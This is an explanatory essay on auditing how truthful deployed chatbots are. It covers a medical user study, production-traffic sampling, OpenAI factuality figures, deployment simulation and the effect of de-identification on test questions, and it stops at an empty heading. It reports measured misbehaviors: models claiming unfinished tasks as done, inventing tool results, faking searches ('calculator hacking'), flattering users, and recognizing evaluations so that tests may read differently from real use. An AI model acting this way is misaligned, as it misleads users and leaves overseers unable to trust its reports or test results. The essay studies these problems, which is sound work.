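Test questions tend to be cleaner than the ones people ask in real use. Majithia and colleagues note that questions written by language models are often grammatically rigid and full of keywords, while people write loosely, at length or ambiguously. They used posts from Reddit and other forums as style examples to make their questions more natural. Stiff wording can make a question easier or harder, and it may help a model detect that it is being tested.

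A randomized study in *Nature Medicine* shows how much can depend on what the user types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem described in writing. Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Participants then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

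The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants and named relevant conditions more often.

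The models caused only part of that fall. The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions the chatbots had mentioned, which separates what the models wrote from how people used it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

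Only the drop from about 95% to about 69% matters for an audit of the model's answers. The further drop to below 34.5% happened because participants often left out the correct suggestions. They had to choose among an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were on the doctors' lists. The ranking of the models also changed. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest with participants, although its lead was within the margin of error.

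In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message left out some of the information needed. The models also misjudged context that a full scenario would have supplied. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line. In another case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

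Exam questions on the same topics would not have exposed these failures. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark for people, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Some of that gap comes from users ignoring good advice, but the models also scored lower in conversation, which shows that the task itself was harder.

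The percentages describe models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were paid volunteers, not frightened patients. The figures don't measure how often the models said something false, since failing to mention a condition isn't a false statement. The study still gives direct evidence that a model can do much worse with real users than on a complete, well-written question about the same illness.

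### Conversations with several turns

Most tests score a single answer to each question. In 7 of the 16 conversations where Bean and colleagues found the participant's first message incomplete, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. An audit of first answers would miss any resulting improvement. It would also miss later errors, such as those in two conversations where the chatbot began with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. Other participants noticed a mistake and steered the chatbot away from it, so further conversation can make the answers better or worse.

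The bias formula applies to conversations if the auditor treats first and later answers as separate kinds. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's answers are first answers, of which 3% are false, and 60% are later answers, of which 6% are false. In use, 4.8% of its answers are false, but the rate in a test of single questions is 3%. Reweighting can't correct this because the test contains no later answers to give more weight.

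A language model playing the user can be a poor substitute for real people. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the scenarios and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario had no relationship to how often the human participants did. A better simulation might match people more closely, but an auditor would have to compare it with real conversations before relying on it.

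### Product settings

An app can also draw on sources that the underlying model lacks. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that in October the company built voting information into ChatGPT in the United States. The information comes from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. A test that reached the underlying model without this feature would not measure what ChatGPT's users see. Web search is another such source. In Anthropic's own test of more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. An auditor who switched search off would be testing a situation that users asking such questions seldom encounter.

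The choice of interface also affects how to read a test of election answers from the midterm campaign, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner founded, commissioned the test, and the research firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The firm used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as its questions. The phrasing is therefore real, but people may write more to a chatbot than they type into a search box.

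In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Because these rates differ so much, the combined 13.9% depends on how many answers the firm collected from each product, which may not match how many voters use it. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

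Gardner doesn't state whether the firm questioned the chatbots through their apps or their developer interfaces, and the difference could be large. Suppose half of Claude's questions went through the developer interface and half of those answers were wrong. To give a combined rate of one in three, the web version would have been wrong about 17% of the time, which is half the published rate but would still leave Claude behind ChatGPT. If both interfaces had similar error rates, one in three would roughly hold for the web version too. An auditor can check whether the rates differ by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, and can then publish the two rates separately.

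## Sampling from the provider's own traffic

A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' questions, in the users' own words and with the earlier messages that give them context. An auditor who samples from those logs avoids most mismatches with real use in topic, wording and conversation length. But companies describe quite different tests as based on "production" (the live service), and only some of these tests can estimate how often users get false answers.

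### Tests that companies base on production traffic

In a uniform sample, every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate estimates the rate in the traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, includes one such measurement. OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users the new model while others kept the old one, and randomly sampled the answers. Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

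A test can also use messages that only resemble real traffic. For the same card, OpenAI scored sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that looked like real ones and "could elicit a bad response". GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, a drop of 64%. That is close to the improvement in live traffic. But OpenAI chose the messages partly because they could elicit sycophancy, so 0.052 isn't the share of ChatGPT answers that are sycophantic.

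A company can also select real messages because a model answered them badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built this set around cases that its models handled poorly. ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 gave an acceptable answer in only 27% of the conversations, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

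Even a mild preference for conversations that went wrong changes an audit's result. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT logs for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely as usual to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models, so an auditor who sampled only such conversations would measure roughly twice the usual rate of breaches. Selecting conversations by users' reactions also misses errors, because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

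### Factuality figures in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's best-known factuality figures come from the GPT-5 card. The company gave four models prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", with web browsing switched on. A grading model, also with web access, then picked out the claims in each answer and looked for errors. The chart that OpenAI published with the test gives these results:

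| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The chart's title refers to "ChatGPT Production Traffic", but the card's text describes prompts representative of that traffic and gives no rule for how OpenAI selected them. OpenAI may have sampled uniformly or chosen prompts to match the main topics. An outsider can't tell which, so can't work out what the sample leaves out.

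In the first two columns, the claim rate includes minor errors, while the answer rate counts only major ones. gpt-5-thinking's claim rate of 4.5% amounts to about one wrong claim for every three answers, but fewer than one answer in twenty had a major error, so most of its errors were probably minor.

The grader adds more uncertainty. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time, and when OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, the grader tended to have caught real errors that the people missed. But a 25% disagreement rate is still large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The ranking of the four models is more trustworthy than their error rates, because any bias in the grader probably affected all four similarly.

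None of these figures is a falsehood rate for ChatGPT as a whole. At launch, a program called a router sent most questions to gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, and users who reached a usage limit got smaller models. Calculating an overall rate would require each model's share of the answers and its falsehood rate on the questions it received.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, again used prompts that the company called representative. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in under 1% of claims in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. According to the news site Aigazine, the rate across all prompts was 0.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking.

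The second number is three-quarters lower than the 4.5% that the August card gave for GPT-5's thinking model, yet the share of that model's answers with a major error rose by half, from 4.8% to 7.3%. These opposite changes suggest that OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader or what it counted as a claim, so readers should compare models only within a card.

OpenAI's system cards for its main 2026 releases give no factuality rate on prompts representative of all ChatGPT traffic. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations (falsehoods that a model makes up). In that model's launch announcement, OpenAI reported only a comparison on prompts where users had flagged a factual error. It also relied on flagged conversations in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added two more sets of prompts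 for an August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Release | Prompts in the factuality test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | "Representative" of traffic | 4.5% of claims wrong (thinking model) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | "Representative" of traffic | 0.8% of claims wrong (thinking model) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Flagged by users | Claims 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's |
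| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | 3% fewer answers with an error than GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged by users, and high-stakes | Error rates about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

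In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that it expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than in production. The fact-heavy set from August comes closer to what an auditor needs, because a truthfulness audit should leave out small talk and poems. But OpenAI chose all three August sets to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate, and states that the values "do not reflect production prevalence".

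Relative improvements can also be hard to interpret without the underlying rates. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this would mean that at least about 19% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were wrong, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that false claims became 23% less common, which would be a much smaller gain.

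### How deployment simulation works

While these factuality tests moved away from ordinary traffic, OpenAI was developing a method that starts from a uniform sample of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. What remains is the conversation prefix.
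2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated search through the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model that looks for each known misbehavior. The share of new answers that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare the result with the forecast.

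Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller an adult can take, gets an answer, and then writes "and for a child?" If the sample includes the second message, the new model receives the whole exchange and answers only the question about the child. In a list of isolated questions, the second message would appear without the name of the drug.

However, the prefix also contains the old model's answer about adults. If that answer was wrong, the new model has to correct it or build on it, which might not have been necessary if the new model had written the earlier answer itself. The method also generates only one answer per prefix, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

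### The traffic that the sample missed

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out:

- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history
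- conversations by OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the developer interface and the coding agent Codex
- conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process

They included only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer. Leaving out the other versions may be the largest gap for anyone who wants to describe ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI ran its August 2026 safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these cover "the vast majority of usage".

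The exclusions probably affect the measured truthfulness. When someone uploads a contract and asks about the notice period, the model can give a kind of false answer that the sample never contains. People may use a Temporary Chat for medical or legal questions they don't want in their history. Much professional use takes place on the enterprise plan or through the developer interface.

A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that the eligible conversations make up 60% of the use that a certificate covers, and that 2% of the answers in them are false. A sample of 700,000 answers would estimate that 2% to within about 0.03 percentage points. But if the rate in the other 40% could be anything from 1% to 6%, the overall rate could be anything from 1.6% to 3.6%. The auditor can sample the missing uses separately or issue a certificate that covers only the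 eligible conversations.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across three releases and compared the 60 resulting forecasts with the observed rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 answers counts as much as going from 10 to 100. The forecasts therefore distinguished rare misbehaviors from common ones well. The correlation doesn't show that the forecast rates were accurate, since forecasts that were all three times too high would have a correlation of 1.

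The multiplicative error better shows how close the forecasts came to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

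A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler guesses, and the simplest is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. On GPT-5.4, the simulation had no overall advantage over that guess. It did better on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows rates per 100,000 answers for the seven categories that involve misleading the user.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
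|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task it didn't finish | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
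| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The simulation was closer in only two of these seven. One of the two was important, because false reports about tools more than tripled. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, while relying on the previous rate would have given no warning of it.

The scoring rule helps to explain the overall result. If the forecast probability is p, and the grader flags K of N answers, the score is

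−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better, because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The same proportional error raises the score more in a common category than in a rare one, so a few common categories dominate the average. The category in the table's first row, which Williams and colleagues call "fabricated facts", is the closest to truthfulness, and it worsened the simulation's average the most. Without it, the simulation would have had a better average than the simple guess.

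Because of a clerical mistake, the researchers first registered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple guess look much worse than it was. They found and corrected the error after seeing the results, but the correction counted against their own method.

The simulation did better where behavior changed. Its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine steadier ones. Across all the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such large changes. This is good evidence that the method can give early warning. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a forecaster can't use the simulation only for those.

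The GPT-5.4 test was also not entirely a true forecast. The researchers registered predictions on March 6, 2026, the day after the model's system card came out and, by their account, before the model's release. They then improved their software and registered new predictions on April 20. The test was still fair because they hadn't yet looked at the outcomes. The other 40 forecasts were reconstructions for models already in use.

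### Errors from old conversations and from imperfect replays

A forecast can go wrong because people's questions changed between the old model and the new one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after GPT-5.4's release by having it answer prefixes from its own conversations. Let F be the forecast from the old model's prefixes, S the simulated rate from the new model's own prefixes, and P the real rate. Then

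F ÷ P = (F ÷ S) × (S ÷ P)

The first factor on the right is the error from old prefixes, because F and S differ only in the conversations used. The second is the error from an unfaithful test environment, because S and P both use GPT-5.4's own conversations. If F is 60, S is 120 and P is 100, the old prefixes halve the estimate and the environment inflates it by a fifth, so the forecast is 40% too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a forecast can be close to the truth by luck.

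The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly blame software that generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. When OpenAI repeated the check on GPT-5.5 for the GPT-5.6 card, the median environment error was 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behavior.

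Better software won't remove the whole problem, because many answers depend on outside information that changes. If someone asked in December who had won the previous night's match and the auditor replays the question in March, a web search may return a different match. The new model could then give a false answer that no user would have received, or find a correction that didn't exist in December. An auditor can reduce this error by replaying questions soon after users ask them or by saving the pages that the original search returned.

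Agents are harder still, since they may edit files or send requests hundreds of times in one task. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. That model had the original code and a record of past responses, and a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. OpenAI has since used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, but only on its employees' work, and it warns that the results don't directly measure safety in outside use.

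For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tried to cancel the environment error by simulating both the old and the new model and comparing the results. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. This works for deciding which model is better, but certifying that fewer than 2% of answers are false requires the actual rate. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A certifier would have to require that the method stay fixed until after the final comparison.

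Old prefixes caused smaller errors, even though the prefixes for GPT-5.4 came from December and January and the researchers measured the outcome from March 12 to 26. They had drawn prefixes from a long period to smooth out seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Their reason was how much the rates changed while a single model was in use. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it did from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the standing instructions rather than from users. Either way, a rate measured over one fortnight can be out of date a month later even without a new release, so an auditor should publish weekly figures alongside the average.

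### Whether models recognize the test

Another advantage of real conversations over written test questions is that they don't look like a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

| Material | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
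| Conventional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

The conventional evaluations included mathematics problems, coding tasks and tests of deception. Their format usually revealed that they were tests, for example when a prompt read like an exam question or required a file named "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the chatbot or getting help with schoolwork.

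This matters for truthfulness because a model that recognizes a test might check its facts more carefully or express uncertainty more often. Suppose a model gives false answers to 6% of questions when it doesn't treat them as a test, and 3% when it does. A conventional evaluation that the model nearly always recognizes would find a rate of about 3%. If the model treats about 5% of questions as a test in both real traffic and a simulated deployment, the rate in each would be about 5.85%.

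The study doesn't establish that this happens with facts. GPT-5.2 classified the records because the researchers asked it to, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while answering. The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for remarks about being in a test of its behavior. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in conventional behavior tests. The model therefore recognizes tests far less often unprompted than when asked, but still often enough in some tests to distort a low falsehood rate. These figures are all for GPT-5.2, and later models may notice subtler clues.

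### From misbehavior rates to a falsehood rate

The study used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the last answer in each conversation for misbehavior, and none of its categories measures how often answers are false. An answer counts as containing fabricated facts only if the model's chain of thought indicates that the information isn't true. If a model gives a user the wrong date or dose and its chain of thought doesn't indicate the error, the answer doesn't count as fabrication.

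GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 0.27% of its answers in real traffic. By Aigazine's figures, 5.8% of the model's answers to representative prompts had a major factual error, about twenty times the rate. The ratio is rough because the prompts and graders differ, but it suggests that most false answers are honest mistakes, which the fabricated-facts category can't detect. OpenAI also describes its grader for fabricated facts as less precise than its other graders, and suspects that the grader wrongly flagged some answers because personal details had been removed from the conversations.

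The method could produce an actual count of falsehoods. OpenAI notes that deployment simulation could estimate any property of a model's answers, and the company already has a grader that checks claims against the web. The sample could be much smaller than the study's because false answers are far more common than most of the misbehaviors it measured. If about 5% of answers are false, about 7,300 randomly chosen answers would be enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. At GPT-5's average of seven or eight claims per answer, the grader would have to check about 55,000 claims, and people would have to recheck enough of them to measure the grader's error rate.

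A sample of that size would miss rare but dangerous falsehoods, such as a lethal dose recommended once in a million answers. Even with its far larger samples, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An auditor worried about such answers has to write questions specifically to look for them, and report the results separately from the rate.

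## What removing personal information does to test questions

People often include names, addresses and other identifying details when they ask a chatbot for help. A provider therefore has good reason to de-identify logged conversations, by removing or replacing those details, before testing a model on them. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for its deployment simulation. De-identification protects users, but it can also change a question's meaning, which makes the model's answers weaker evidence of how it handles the original.

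### One question under five methods

Redaction replaces every personal detail with the same mark, so a reader can't tell one removed name from another. Masking hides only part of each detail and may leave the first two letters. Generalization replaces each detail with a broader description, such as "an English town" for Shrewsbury. A consistent placeholder is a numbered label that stands for the same person or place throughout a conversation. A realistic substitute is another name of the same kind. The table applies each method to a question whose correct answer is 1809.

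| Method | What the model receives | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | In what year was Charles Darwin born in Shrewsbury? | 1809 |
| Redaction | In what year was REDACTED born in REDACTED? | Disappears |
| Masking | In what year was Chxxxxx Daxxxx born in Shxxxxxxxx? | Survives if the model guesses the names |
| Generalization | In what year was a scientist born in an English town? | Becomes impossible to check, because many years would be right |
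| Consistent placeholders | In what year was PERSON-1 born in TOWN-1? | Disappears, unless the conversation supplies it |
| Realistic substitutes | In what year was Edward Jenner born in Berkeley? | Changes to 1749 |

The question can still be answered after masking only because the visible letters identify Darwin, so the masking wouldn't have protected a private person either. Placeholders work better in longer conversations. If the user had pasted in a biography, the sentence "PERSON-1 was born in TOWN-1 in 1809" would still contain the answer, as long as the software hadn't removed the date.

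Jenner was born in Berkeley, but most substitution software doesn't try to match people with their true birthplaces. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that generates fake details of the right type, so that "Sarah Mitchell" becomes "Ashley Wise". If it also picked a town at random, the question might become "When was Ashley Wise born in Ludlow?", which could have no correct answer or several.

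Jathanna's program has rules to limit this damage. It keeps Wyoming in a question about the state's tax benefits, where Wyoming is the topic, but replaces it in a statement that someone lives there. If a user asks which pharmacies are open near an address, the program changes the house number by two to eight. If a message mentions a subject such as HIV, abortion, domestic violence or immigration, these exceptions don't apply, and the program replaces all the personal information it detects. This is sensible for privacy, but in an audit it would distort questions about the nearest clinic or shelter more than questions about restaurants, even though a false answer about a clinic can do more harm.

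### How the measured rate changes

Suppose the answers to 20% of factual queries depend on names. The model gives false answers to 25% of these queries and to 5% of the others, so its true falsehood rate is 9%. The table shows what an audit would find if the auditor handled the queries that depend on names in different ways and left the others unchanged.

| Treatment of the named queries | Calculation | Measured rate |
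|---|---|---|
| Kept as users asked them | 20% × 25% + 80% × 5% | 9% |
| Dropped | 5% | 5% |
| Redacted, and the model always declines to answer | 20% × 0% + 80% × 5% | 4% |
| Redacted, and the model guesses wrongly half the time | 20% × 50% + 80% × 5% | 14% |
| Given famous names, with 5% false answers | 20% × 5% + 80% × 5% | 5% |

Dropping the named queries causes coverage error, because the sample no longer includes the questions that the model handles worst. It can also lead to two models being ranked in the wrong order, for instance if one does much better than the other on named queries but slightly worse on the rest.

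If the auditor keeps the redacted queries and the model declines to answer them, the measured error rate is even lower than if the auditor had dropped them, because each refusal counts as an answer without an error. That scoring is reasonable when a model declines a hard question, but here the redaction caused the refusal. A user who asked the original question would have received a false answer one time in four. The auditor should therefore treat refusals caused by redaction as missing results.

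De-identification can also make a question easier or harder while leaving it answerable. Models probably know more about famous people than obscure ones, so replacing a local councillor's name with a president's makes the question easier. Removing a date or a town can make a question harder if that detail distinguished two people with the same name.

If an auditor knows only that de-identification spoiled 20% of the queries, the true rate of false answers could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. It is 4% if the model would have answered none of the spoiled queries falsely, and 24% if it would have answered all of them falsely. This range is too wide for a certificate, but it shows why an audit should report how many queries the software altered.

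### Benchmark scores with and without names

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues measured the effect on five models in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026). They asked each of 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks twice, first in its original wording and then with consistent placeholders for names, places, sums of money and other details. They used a list of the replacements to restore the original names in the answers before scoring them. The table shows scores on three of the benchmarks, first for the original questions and then for the versions with placeholders.

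| Model | RGB: answering from supplied passages | MedQA: medical exam questions | TruthfulQA: common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.45 → 0.51 |

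RGB requires a model to find and combine facts from several passages while ignoring irrelevant ones. The models' average score on it halved, from 0.69 to 0.35. On TruthfulQA, scores rose for four models and held roughly steady for GPT-4o mini. On the other nine benchmarks, most scores fell, but by no more than ten points.

The number of removed details doesn't explain the collapse on RGB. Its questions and passages contain an average of 79 names and other details, but MUSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, averages 67, and no model lost more than three points on it. A puzzle about three suspects works just as well with the names PERSON-1, PERSON-2 and PERSON-3, as long as the labels stay distinct. When the researchers replaced every detail in the MUSR puzzles with the same generic mark, GPT-4o mini scored 0.52, compared with 0.70 with distinct placeholders. Part of that gap may come from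 the scoring software, which checked answers for names that nobody could restore. Telling the model that the prompt had been anonymized made no consistent difference.

For TruthfulQA, the researchers suggest that names prompt models to repeat false claims from their training data, so removing a name makes the error less likely. If they are right, an audit with de-identified questions would miss some of the misconceptions that models pass on to users. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the paper's TruthfulQA example shows the opposite effect. A model correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science. After the software replaced "Europe" with a placeholder, the model answered with an invented placeholder instead of a country and scored zero.

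These scores can't be converted into falsehood rates, because a refusal and a false answer both score zero. An audit's falsehood rate would fall if the drop on RGB came mostly from refusals, and rise if it came mostly from wrong guesses. The paper's examples include some confident guesses. One question gave the euro's price as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and a model correctly concluded that the euro had risen. With both prices hidden, it concluded that the euro had fallen.

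The software also removed much that wasn't personal. It replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and three of the four answer options in a medical question. A detector that removed only private details would do less damage. Restoring the names, on the other hand, makes de-identification look less harmful than it would be in many audits. If a provider has permanently redacted its logs, a grader has no list linking PERSON-1 to a real person and can't look up that person's birthday.

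Differences of a point or two deserve little weight. In the medical example, the reference answer is C, but the paper shows the model leaning toward A and getting full marks, which suggests a fault in the scoring. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at working out what a placeholder stands for or at recognizing that a question has become unanswerable. These two improvements would affect a falsehood rate differently.

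### Studies of everyday prompts

Many requests to chatbots contain names that don't affect the facts in the answer, so the loss in ordinary use could be smaller than on a benchmark like RGB. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) used real ChatGPT prompts that contained personal details. A language model compared the quality of the answers to the original and anonymized prompts, and the researchers reported a score out of 100 for each method.

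| Method | Personal details removed | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects and replaces personal details | 75% | 70 |
| Random noise added while a model paraphrases the prompt | 84% | 49 |
| GPT-5 rewrites the prompt after simulated attempts to identify people | 94% | 46 |
| A small model with automatically improved instructions (Mistral) | 85% | 83 |
| A small model with automatically improved instructions (Qwen) | 98% | 79 |

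The removal method evidently matters a great deal, since the Qwen model removed more personal details than GPT-5 and still preserved the answers much better. The researchers used only prompts that contained personal details, so the losses would be smaller across all traffic.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) found that prompts to some models can lose most of their personal details without making the answers worse. The study used 315 real chatbot messages, each with at least three personal details. For each message, a program started with the most heavily redacted version and restored details step by step until a judge model found the answer as good as the original. With GPT-5, the program could delete 85.7% of the details and generalize another 8.6%, so 5.7% had to stay. With the smallest model tested, 69.7% had to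 stay.

The 85.7% is a best case. The program checked the answers as it removed details and kept any that an answer needed, which ordinary redaction software doesn't do. The researchers also restored the names before judging, and the judge assessed how well the answer did the task, which isn't the same as checking its facts.

Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models handle missing details better, but in the benchmark experiment by Deußer and colleagues, performance fell the most for the two strongest models. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. A model can write a good letter to PERSON-1, and software can insert the name afterward, but no model can look up when PERSON-1 was born. Because a truthfulness audit leaves out most letter-writing requests and keeps the factual questions, removing personal information is likely to reduce performance more in an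 audit than in a study of general requests.

*Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) found that redaction barely affected software that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original case documents and between 0.84 and 0.86 on redacted ones. But each document ran to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the applicant's name rarely decides a case. The result may not carry over to short factual questions, which offer far less context to make up for a missing name.

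Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about realistic substitutes because they compared different texts. Jathanna compared 1,123 machine-written queries with their altered versions and found them 94.9% similar with substitutes and 81.6% similar with type labels such as PERSON. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, had a model summarize documents before and after anonymization, and the summaries changed less with labels than with substitutes. On their measure, a summary scores lower if it contains a substitute name, even if it describes the altered document correctly. Jathanna's measure is weak for an auditor because two questions can score as similar when their correct answers differ. For example, the questions about Darwin and Jenner look much alike, but 1809 is a false answer to one of them.

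### Detector mistakes

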